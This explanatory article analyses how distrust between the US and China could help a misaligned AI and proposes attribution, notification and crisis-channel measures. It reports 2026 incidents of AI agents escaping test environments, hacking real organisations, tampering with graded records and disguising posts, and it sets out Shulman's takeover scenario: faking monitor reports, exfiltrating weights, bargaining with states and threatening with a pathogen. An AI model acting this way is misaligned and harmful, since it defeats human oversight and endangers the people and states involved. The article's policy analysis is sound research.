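# Measures between rival states to stop a misaligned AI exploiting their distrust

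## How distrust between states could help a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If one began to do serious harm, the American and Chinese governments would hold most of the means of stopping it. According to the Washington think tank Brookings, American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the leading models, and the most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries. But the two governments are rivals, and each tends to see the other's moves in AI as a bid for advantage. An AI system that nobody controls could benefit from this distrust, in some cases without trying to.

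Researchers and former officials have proposed joint measures for the two states. These include ways to identify who or what caused an incident, an agreed procedure for warning the other side, permanent communication links for crises, common limits on military AI, arrangements to halt AI systems in both countries at once, and ways to verify each side's statements. In September 2026 the United States and China announced one such measure, a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents.

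### Misalignment and loss of control

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing in their aims line by line. Many different aims can produce the same rewarded behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) illustrates this problem with a video game experiment. Researchers rewarded a program only when it collected a coin, which usually lay at the end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. It had learned to aim for the end of the level because doing so had earned the same rewards as getting the coin throughout training. The reward was correct in this case, but in others the reward itself does not match what people want, and the system finds an unintended way to earn it.

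A program that misses a coin harms nobody, but the worry grows with ability, because a system with almost any aim will do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more money, computers and influence. The system need not be malicious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) borrows a comparison from Stephen Hawking, that people who build a dam may flood an anthill without hating ants. While such a system was still weaker than the people around it, it would also have a reason to hide its aims until it could act on them. Researchers call this scheming, and its likelihood is disputed. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

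A plain malfunction is different because the system has no hidden aim and simply gets something wrong. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, expect that some malfunctions would continue even if someone solved the alignment problem.

Either can end in loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues found that existing definitions disagree on basic points, such as whether the AI must be smarter than humans and whether people could ever regain control. They suggest sorting cases by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to interrupt. Mild deviations do some damage and are easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. Diplomacy matters most for bounded loss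 of control, since containing a mild deviation hardly requires it and it cannot help after extinction.

### Five openings

Containing an escaped AI would be hard for a single government, and two hostile governments would also have to worry about each other. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and two other Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the charge groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The two countries' presidents were due to discuss AI, among other things, a few weeks later.

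A state might blame its rival for what an AI did. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a New York company that runs a platform for AI models and data, found an AI agent in its systems. The agent had got in through a malicious dataset and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was an AI but not which one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company learned only the following week that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI had lowered its models' safeguards for a test of hacking skill, and the models broke out of the test environment to get the test's solution.

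The agent was not scheming against anyone, and the incident ended amicably because both companies are American and OpenAI came forward. If the agent had instead got into a Chinese ministry's systems during a standoff over Taiwan, Washington would have been the obvious suspect for several days, and any response by Beijing would have hit the wrong party while the agent kept running. Military planners are poorly prepared to recognise that an AI is responsible. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a blind spot in defence planning, which covers human enemies, whether states or not, but leaves out an AI acting for itself. The research organisation RAND has run an exercise on this sort of confusion, called Robot Insurgency. A scheming AI could make matters worse by planting false evidence.

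Then there is the question of who stops first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up worse off. In slightly simplified notation, country *i* tries to maximise

$$U_i = m_i - \psi m_j$$

where $m_i$ is the capability of its own AI, $m_j$ is the capability of its rival's, and $\psi$ is a positive number that measures how much the rivalry matters. If country *i* slows down to make its systems safer and country *j* does not, $m_i$ falls behind and $U_i$ drops. Both countries can see this, so both settle for less safety than they would choose together.

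However, the formula doesn't count what each country would lose if an AI escaped. With that loss included, the answer depends on how much one country could achieve by halting alone. If dangerous systems are running in both countries, switching off one country's systems may hardly reduce the danger, while switching off both countries' would reduce it a great deal. A government might then be willing to stop if it knew the other had stopped too. This offers better prospects for cooperation than the prisoner's dilemma, but distrust can still prevent it.

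Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, gave an example in a 2023 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. A country with a lead of a year or two can delay building robot armies that might one day overthrow it, perhaps because of an ordinary fault. Once its rivals are close behind, its leaders may build them anyway, because the country would be helpless without them.

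Governments and companies also have reasons to hide their failures. Admitting one shows a rival what a system can do and how poorly its owners guard it. Admissions also earn little credit. By early August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), an analysis from China's state news agency, devoted a section to the suspicion that this was commercial hype, and quoted an academic in London who said OpenAI's warning "conveniently serves as an ad". A Chinese laboratory that had a similar accident that month could hardly have expected Washington to be more charitable. If it had kept quiet, American engineers would have missed a warning about a fault that their own models might share. A misaligned AI can benefit from this secrecy without hiding anything itself,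 because the same failure can happen again.

A bargain, by contrast, requires a scheming AI. The AI offers one state an advantage and asks for protection or resources in return. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2016 scenario by the researcher Lukas Gloor in which an AI sends its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, preferably "ones who have little to lose", and promises to help them achieve world domination.

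Finally, an AI can corrupt the advice or agreements that both sides depend on. According to a CNN story retold in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026 because an intelligence report said that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review showed that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". The chatbot's error was accidental, but a model could also be consistently biased. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warns that Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's, tend to escalate in national security settings. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and CSIS is an American think tank, and each describes a danger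 from the other country's AI. A scheming system could distort advice deliberately. It could also distort a treaty, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, where the two countries' AIs negotiate a deal that serves their own interests.

### Shulman's bargaining AI

Shulman gives a much fuller account than Gloor, whose idea takes up one sentence. In Shulman's account, AI systems trying to take over first hack the servers they run on and take control of the software meant to monitor and correct them. After that, their supervisors see only reassuring reports. The systems could then wait while people build more computers and robots for them. Some might act sooner, because a newer model could replace them or someone could find them out. Those systems would need land, electricity and workers, which states have.

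In Shulman's scenario, the misaligned AI copies its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the laboratory and approaches governments that are behind in AI. If the United States and its allies are ahead, his candidates are North Korea, Russia and China. The AI asks them for workers and infrastructure for robots or server farms that it will control, and in return offers technology that lets them catch up. Because neither side has much reason to trust the other, the AI starts with things whose benefit is immediate and easy to check. It can add that the leading powers are continuing their AI development regardless, and that another government may accept the deal if this one refuses.

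The AI could also back its offer with threats. In one version, it releases a slow-acting pathogen and gives the remedy only to those who surrender. It would not need many partners, because it could make each of them much stronger, for example by locating an enemy's nuclear submarines. Attacking those partners would soon become too dangerous for anyone to risk, and the AI would build up its own industry under their protection.

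Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman answered that the AI would have plenty of arguments, and that treating its partners well afterwards would require so little of it that the promise was not totally unbelievable. A government's acceptance is still the weakest step in the story. Bengio and colleagues observe that deals tend to hold while neither party can be sure of winning a fight, so an AI would probably keep its word only until it was strong enough to break it, and a government can foresee this.

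A state might accept a misaligned AI's offer if the alternative looked just as bad. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. Delaney adds that a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence would be no better for China than American dominance. But if China's leaders saw the two outcomes as equally bad, they might gamble on the AI's offer. That offer would be much less attractive if they believed American promises of restraint.

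Shulman did not think any of this was certain, and in 2023 he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. Large server farms are easy to find and destroy. An AI in training must also keep producing work that its human evaluators rate highly, including plans for preventing AI rebellions, so its position is harder than that of any human conspirator in history. Three years later, the escape part of the scenario looks less speculative because several models have got out of their test environments, but there is no real case of the bargaining part yet.

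### Cortés and his allies

Shulman mentioned the conquistadors as a historical analogy, and Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, works out the comparison. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, to conquer an empire of several million people. The army that took the Aztec capital in 1521 had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many of them from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Afterwards the Spaniards broke their treaties and subjugated their allies as well.

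Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. He took the emperor hostage, allied with some Inca generals and then ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand men. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, also with the help of local allies, and against enemies who sometimes had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with a modest lead in technology and diplomatic skill can occasionally conquer a great deal, provided it can set the locals against each other. Applied to AI, this suggests a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, in which the advisers are in charge by the end.

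Kokotajlo says that the essay is not a historian's work and proves nothing about AI. Readers, including Matthew Barnett, raised the serious objection that disease helped make the conquests possible. Smallpox wrecked the Aztec chain of command. It also killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo at first conceded that the lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this after reading three long books on the subject.

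Afonso is the best counterexample to Barnett's objection about disease, because he had no plague to help him. But he took ports and left the empires behind them standing, so his conquest was also the smallest. An AI also needs a power supply that people could cut off, a weakness Cortés did not have. The essay therefore does not show that a small AI could conquer the world, but it does suggest that a state could help a misaligned AI by mistaking its rival for the worse enemy. The Tlaxcalans and others made that mistake about the Aztecs when they supplied Cortés with an army, and a state today could repeat it without any epidemic.

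### Would an AI need states, and would they help it?

A sufficiently capable AI might not need to bargain with foreign governments. Bengio and colleagues describe one that copies itself across the internet, steals cryptocurrency and pays people to do what it cannot do itself. In Shulman's scenario of an AI that waits, its owners build everything for it, so it needs no foreign government. If so, a measure that prevented secret bargains would leave these routes open. Still, Shulman doubts that anyone could build a nation's military with stolen money. Governments would matter most to an AI that can escape a laboratory but cannot yet supply itself with chips and electricity. Governments also have the best chance of stopping an AI of this kind.

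Rival states might also unite against a misaligned AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an AI system escapes, copies itself onto rented servers and disables critical infrastructure, killing hundreds of people. The United States and China respond by agreeing to limit new training runs. This is plausible, and Brookings sees a similar common interest in stopping terrorists and criminals who use AI. But the scenario depends on the AI attacking openly and on both governments knowing that an AI was responsible. A more patient AI would give them no such reason to cooperate. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The escapes of July and August were still followed by a quarrel over copied models in September, though the two governments planned to talk despite it.

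### Feasibility and robustness

Any measure against this has to pass two tests. One is feasibility, which means that rival governments would adopt the measure and keep to it even when it disadvantaged them. Reaching agreement can be slow, as Jake Sullivan (2026) shows in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping declared that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few reasonable people would disagree with that, but it took more than a year to negotiate. China distrusts American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere. Keeping an agreement may be harder than making one. Sullivan notes that inspectors can count missiles but that algorithms are harder to inspect, and Delaney expects that without confidence in the other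 side's compliance, each government will feel pressure to break the deal first.

The other test is robustness, meaning whether the measure still works when an AI is trying to defeat it. A crisis line may be cheap and easy to agree on, but it is of little use if the AI can imitate the voice at the other end. An order to shut down has to reach the servers by a path that the AI does not control. A measure that fails this test can still be worth having, because only the secret bargain strictly requires a scheming AI. A chatbot that misreads a cargo manifest, for example, is making a mistake and not trying to defeat the measure.

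A measure also can't pass the test once and for all, because a more capable AI might get round it. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to playing a superhuman chess program, where a player can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Rendall and colleagues think that people could no more control a superintelligence bent on thwarting them than small children could control an adult, and that the only chance to stop it comes earlier. So it makes sense to ask how capable an AI would have to be to get round each measure, and whether the two governments could have the measure working before such an AI exists.

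## Telling an AI acting on its own from a rival's attack

An AI that escapes during a standoff gains time while each government suspects the other. Attribution means working out who or what caused an incident, and whether a state intended it. Quick and convincing attribution would deny the AI that time and let a government decide whether to treat its rival as an enemy or a partner. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise suggests that much depends on that decision.

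### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025 with different players each time. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the most senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a course of action to the president, while a facilitator acted as National Security Advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

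In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are happening in other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and have since spread around the world and begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their aims are unknown.

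In every run the players argued about who was responsible, especially whether China was involved. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work with China at once to lock down networks. The players thought these options ruled each other out, because a country can hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for deep technical cooperation. They also found it hard to wait for better information, because fear of another attack pushed them towards more aggressive measures.

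The players asked for tools that would have made the choice easier, including ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. In all four runs they wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, which the two governments would set up beforehand so that both already understood the danger. They also wanted to be able to shut down particular machines rather than everything at once, but doubted that the government could do either. Many robots come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to help shut them down. In one run, players pointed out that an AI this widespread would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they would need a means of communication they could still trust.

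This role-play cannot show how often a government would blame the wrong party, because it had so few players and no real deaths or careers were at stake. RAND's figures add up to 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts. Only officials played in the fourth run, whereas nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Because the players represented only the American side, the exercise cannot show whether China would have answered the back channel either.

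The second turn was also easier than reality, because the players received a confirmed answer. A real president would more likely get a probability, and agencies might disagree about it. But even with a small group, the exercise showed that the options conflict, because the same 26 deaths could be a reason to mobilise against China or to cooperate with it.

### From the victim's logs to the developer's

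An investigation usually starts with the victim's logs, the automatic records of activity on its computers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an AI-assisted monitoring system flagged the intrusion, and the company used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours instead of the usual days and separated the real damage from decoys. The commercial models it tried first refused the job because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, so an American company used a Chinese model to investigate what turned out to be an attack by American models.

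Network traces can show where an attack's traffic came from, but they often lead only to a rented server or a hijacked account, and they do not show whether a person is in charge. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign that investigators traced to a suspected criminal. The suspect's agents fixed their own errors and changed their network addresses without an operator. A victim would have seen much the same activity if nobody had been behind the agents.

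An AI's habits may then reveal which model it was. In May 2026 someone flooded RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, with malicious packages, and it had to suspend new registrations. The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew who was behind the attack. Four months later the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, linked it to OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the group found hundreds of packages with "oai" in the name or the author field. It also found that agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki had used the same methods to look for similar files. OpenAI had already admitted that the wiki agents were its own, and it now confirmed that the RubyGems agents were too.

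Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the resemblance to the wiki case the most convincing part of the evidence. The labels are weaker evidence because anyone who wanted to frame OpenAI could have typed them. A forger faking the resemblance would have had to copy the wiki agents' activity in May, but it did not become public until September.

The developer usually has the best evidence. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record the instructions it received, the actions it took and often the reasoning it wrote down. In the Hugging Face case these records settled the matter, but only once OpenAI had looked at them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team there noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people who later had to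 respond did not grasp what this meant. A security alert on July 19 started the investigation that led to Hugging Face a day later, and OpenAI went public on July 21. But two people told Reuters that OpenAI had realised its agent was responsible on July 16, when it read Hugging Face's announcement, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. If they are right, OpenAI waited five days before telling the public, which would be a long time in a military crisis.

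Hugging Face noticed the intruders, but some other organisations did not notice theirs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic found out only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 old test runs. It contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and that Google learned of this in late July from Irregular, the Israeli firm that ran the tests.

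Developers can also miss incidents even when they search for them. Anthropic's July search missed a fourth case, from January, which was discovered in August while the company was gathering records for outside investigators. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. A government that asked its own laboratories whether they were responsible for an attack might therefore relay an honest but false denial.

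The UK's AI Security Institute was much quicker with its own agents. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute's security team saw data leaving a test system on July 28 through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The institute ended all the test runs within an hour. Agents had been acting against real people and organisations since July 25, and one had invented several identities to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The institute knew at once whose agents they were because it was running them. A foreign government targeted by the agents would have had only the invented identities as evidence of who was responsible.

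### Whether anyone meant it

After a government identifies the model and company behind an attack, it still needs to know, above all, whether a person ordered it. It would also like to know what the AI was trying to do, because an AI that is cheating on a test may stop when the test ends, but one that is gathering power will continue.

Both questions have fairly good answers in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI concluded that no human had directed the agents' actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's interpretation, which matches OpenAI's account that the agents were trying to get the test's solution. The two companies had access to different records, although they were working together by then.

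An AI's own account of its motives is weaker evidence. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, partly because the models had written that they thought the real companies were part of a simulation. By September, it regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the record and strengthened the signs that its targets were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. AISI is similarly unsure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

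Anthropic had the complete records and the model itself, and it still changed its mind within weeks. Beijing would have neither, and it would also have to consider that a state can order an attack and then blame a runaway AI. That excuse becomes more believable as real escapes become more common, so accidents at American companies could make a later Chinese denial harder to judge, and accidents at Chinese companies could do the same for an American denial.

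### Where attribution breaks down

A false flag is an attack designed to get a third party blamed. A misaligned AI could stage one by writing in Chinese, working Beijing office hours or using tools that earlier investigations had linked to Chinese spies. The 2026 agents were mostly poor at this kind of deception. One on RubyGems left a comment describing its own program as a malicious crawler for documents from Southwark, a London borough. But when people challenged one of AISI's agents in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Simon (2026) notes in *The Crowd in the Machine* that some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records they expected a grader to judge them on, and succeeded in a small share of the detected cases.

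Identifying the model may also point to the wrong country. According to The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*, Anthropic uncovered an espionage campaign in 2025 that used its Claude models, and the attackers were apparently linked to China. An investigator who had recognised only the model would have suspected an American. Investigators could also misidentify the model. If Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, as the US government alleges, the two may come to write alike.

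In the espionage case, Anthropic could at least watch the attackers because they were using its servers. If thieves copy a model's weights and run them elsewhere, the developer has no records of what the model does after the theft. With an open-weight model, there may be no such records from the start, and thousands of people could have been running it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) lists open models among the obstacles to detecting a loss of control. It advises governments to help protect weights and to consider making companies report incidents. These measures would help with models that stay on their developers' servers, but not much with models that anyone can download.

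Evidence that an AI acted on its own often exists, but its owner withholds it. Google thought its Gemini incidents did not call for public disclosure because they had not harmed the companies that were hacked, and it confirmed them to the Wall Street Journal months later, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Governments may lack the evidence too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional crisis, run with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals exploited a state-funded model. The officials had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share, and they debated whether to give threat intelligence only to close partners or also to potential adversaries. Sharing evidence would be harder still between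 the United States and China. To prove that an AI had acted alone, the United States might have to show China the records of an unreleased model, and sharing intelligence that supported the claim might reveal how American spies had obtained it.

### A worked example

Governments will rarely be certain who is behind an attack, so it helps to see how much a single piece of evidence can change their estimate. Suppose someone has attacked a country's power grid, and analysts consider only two explanations, a rival state and a rogue AI. They think a rival state is four times as likely, which puts the chance of a rogue AI at 20 percent.

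Investigators then discover that the attacker spent hours on pointless work, such as breaking into systems to fetch documents that were already public. The analysts would expect to see this in 60 percent of rogue AI attacks and in 20 percent of state attacks. The evidence, $E$, is therefore three times likelier if a rogue AI is responsible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies this ratio by the original odds:

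$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid E)}{P(\text{state} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{AI})}{P(E \mid \text{state})} \times \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{state})} = \frac{0.6}{0.2} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{3}{4}$$

Odds of 3 to 4 mean a chance of 3 in 7, or about 43 percent. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 such attacks, 20 would come from a rogue AI and 80 from a state. The pointless work would turn up in 12 of the 20 and 16 of the 80, so a rogue AI would be behind 12 of the 28 attacks that showed it, or 3 in 7.

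A state attack is still the more likely explanation, at 57 percent. But retaliation now carries a 43 percent risk of hitting a country that did nothing, while an offer of cooperation would more likely than not go to the attacker. To be 90 percent confident that a rogue AI was responsible, the analysts would need combined evidence 36 times more likely if a rogue AI attacked than if a state did. Several weaker findings could together reach that level if they are independent. Three clues from a log that the attacker may have edited can't be treated as independent, so they count as closer to one clue than three.

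The ratio of three also holds only if neither side disguises its attacks. If states learned to make their attacks look like the work of runaway agents, the same pointless work might appear in 40 percent of state attacks, and the chance that a rogue AI was responsible would drop from 43 to 27 percent. If rogue AIs learned to avoid such work, so that it appeared in only 20 percent of their attacks, the same rate as in undisguised state attacks, finding it would leave the chance at 20 percent.

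Distrust affects the conclusion by changing the starting odds. A government that initially thought an attack by its rival was nine times as likely as an AI acting on its own would, on the same evidence, put the probability that the AI acted on its own at only 25 percent. A government that started at even odds would put it at 75 percent. The accused government may know that it ordered nothing, and its word could be valuable evidence if it promptly reports the incident and the other side believes it.

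The example also leaves out criminals and configuration errors in tests, the explanation that fits most of the 2026 incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces the cases at Meta and Anthropic to such errors, not to state attacks or bids for power by an AI. If a Chinese company made a similar error and people in Los Angeles died, Washington might hold Beijing responsible for failing to supervise the company, even though Beijing had ordered nothing. The two governments could disagree about Beijing's responsibility even if they agreed on every technical fact.

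### What can be done before the answer comes

Some responses make sense whoever is responsible for an attack. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise called these "no-regret" options. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare ways to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

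The real victims of 2026 acted in much the same way. RubyGems closed registrations without knowing who it was keeping out. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen passwords and keys before it had heard from OpenAI. Willison notes that when OpenAI got in touch to have some credentials revoked, it learned that they had already been revoked because of the attack, and that its own agents were the attackers.

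Governments could make some of these steps automatic. For accidents, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends circuit-breakers, which are interventions prepared in advance that trigger automatically, as when a stock exchange suspends trading. Against an AI that deliberately resists, Gruetzemacher prefers a series of increasingly severe steps, each needing authorisation, because such an AI would adapt and might leave dormant copies behind. Choosing between the two approaches again requires some idea of intent, but a circuit-breaker could still go first and give investigators more time, even if it did not fully resolve the incident.

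Some no-regret options are risky during a standoff. Isolating a data centre in Virginia does not threaten China, but sealing off military command networks during a Taiwan crisis could look like preparation for war, and China might respond in kind. The safest steps are those a government takes on its own territory and a rival can recognise as defensive.

### Investigating together

Neither government has much reason to believe the other's laboratories, so a joint technical investigation could add credibility that a better national one could not. A partial model exists within the United States. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices over six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) begins by stating that, except where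 noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This tells readers something about how secrecy affected the result. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the warning signs from May fell outside their task. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers records outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

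A joint American and Chinese team could compare the records that an attack leaves at both ends. Suppose an American company's AI agents had broken into a Chinese ministry's computers. The company and the ministry could each deposit a sealed copy of their logs before seeing the other's, so that neither could tailor its account. If the times and actions matched, both governments would know which system was responsible. They would still not know whether someone had ordered the attack, so the team would also need to see the agents' instructions and interview the staff who ran them.

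Complete access is hard to imagine. OpenAI had never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and American officials who accuse Chinese companies of copying models would not want Chinese engineers to have access to it. A narrower exchange of times, network addresses and the instructions the AI was operating under looks more realistic, particularly if both sides agree in advance on what to share. It would also be faster. METR's report appeared more than six weeks after the intrusion began, while a state might have to decide whether to mobilise in the first few days.

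A capable AI could try to defeat even a joint investigation by changing the logs at both ends. Developers and likely victims can make this harder by keeping copies that no networked computer can rewrite. The AI would probably have to recruit people to falsify those copies too, but it could keep the two governments arguing for a week by doing much less.

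## Telling a rival about an AI incident

Incident notification means that one government tells another, under an agreed procedure, that an AI incident has happened. A government that has lost control of an AI may know within hours that it ordered no attack, while the victim is still examining its logs. An early and believable message would deprive the misaligned AI of the time it gains while the victim suspects the wrong culprit. It would also prompt engineers in the victim's country to check their own models for the same fault.

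### From the laboratory to the other capital

One of OpenAI's accidents in 2026 affected a foreign government. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the company said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's computers, a warning to Beijing would have had to go through several intermediaries.

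Before a state can warn its rival, someone at the company has to notice the incident, which took months in several of the 2026 cases. A scheming AI would probably interfere with detection if it could, because nobody can warn a rival about an incident they haven't noticed.

The company then needs to tell its government, but the law may not require it to. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may not qualify. The report also goes to the state government rather than the federal one. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one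 hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators four hours. However, these rules mainly concern trouble in an operator's own network, so they are poorly suited to a model that does harm in someone else's.

Once officials know about an incident, they must decide whether it is serious enough to report abroad. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which previews work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh would count a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They would not count slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. This definition excludes trivial incidents, but it might also exclude the imaginary case of the Chinese health ministry. A model that entered the ministry's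 systems, read some statistics and left would have done little damage, yet Beijing could easily mistake the intrusion for the first stage of a cyberattack. A better test might be whether the other government would suspect an attack if it discovered the incident by itself.

The message can be short. The receiving side needs to know when the incident began, which network addresses the AI is using, whether it is still running, and how to block it. The sender will not know everything in the first hours, so it makes sense to send what is certain and add the rest later. Elmgren and Koh recommend a standard template with shared categories, which the two governments could base on existing schemes such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. Officials would then not have to work out, in translation and during an emergency, what the other side means by "loss of control".

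As well as confirming receipt, the Chinese side could help by blocking the addresses, preserving its logs and telling the Americans whether the same agents had turned up elsewhere. Weeks later, engineers from both countries could review the incident and change the template or the threshold if either had failed.

### Two designs from IAPS

Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel that would carry only technical facts about incidents and commit neither government to any action. Between emergencies, officials would use it for routine exchanges to stay in practice. Three tiers would govern when they used the channel and how it worked in each case. The tiers draw on the distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them.

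Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department as the American host, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notifications about nuclear weapons. The Chinese hosts could be the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. Both pairings would combine diplomats with technical experts. The existing defence telephone link lacks such expertise, and a call requires 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because China tends to cut military contacts first when relations worsen.

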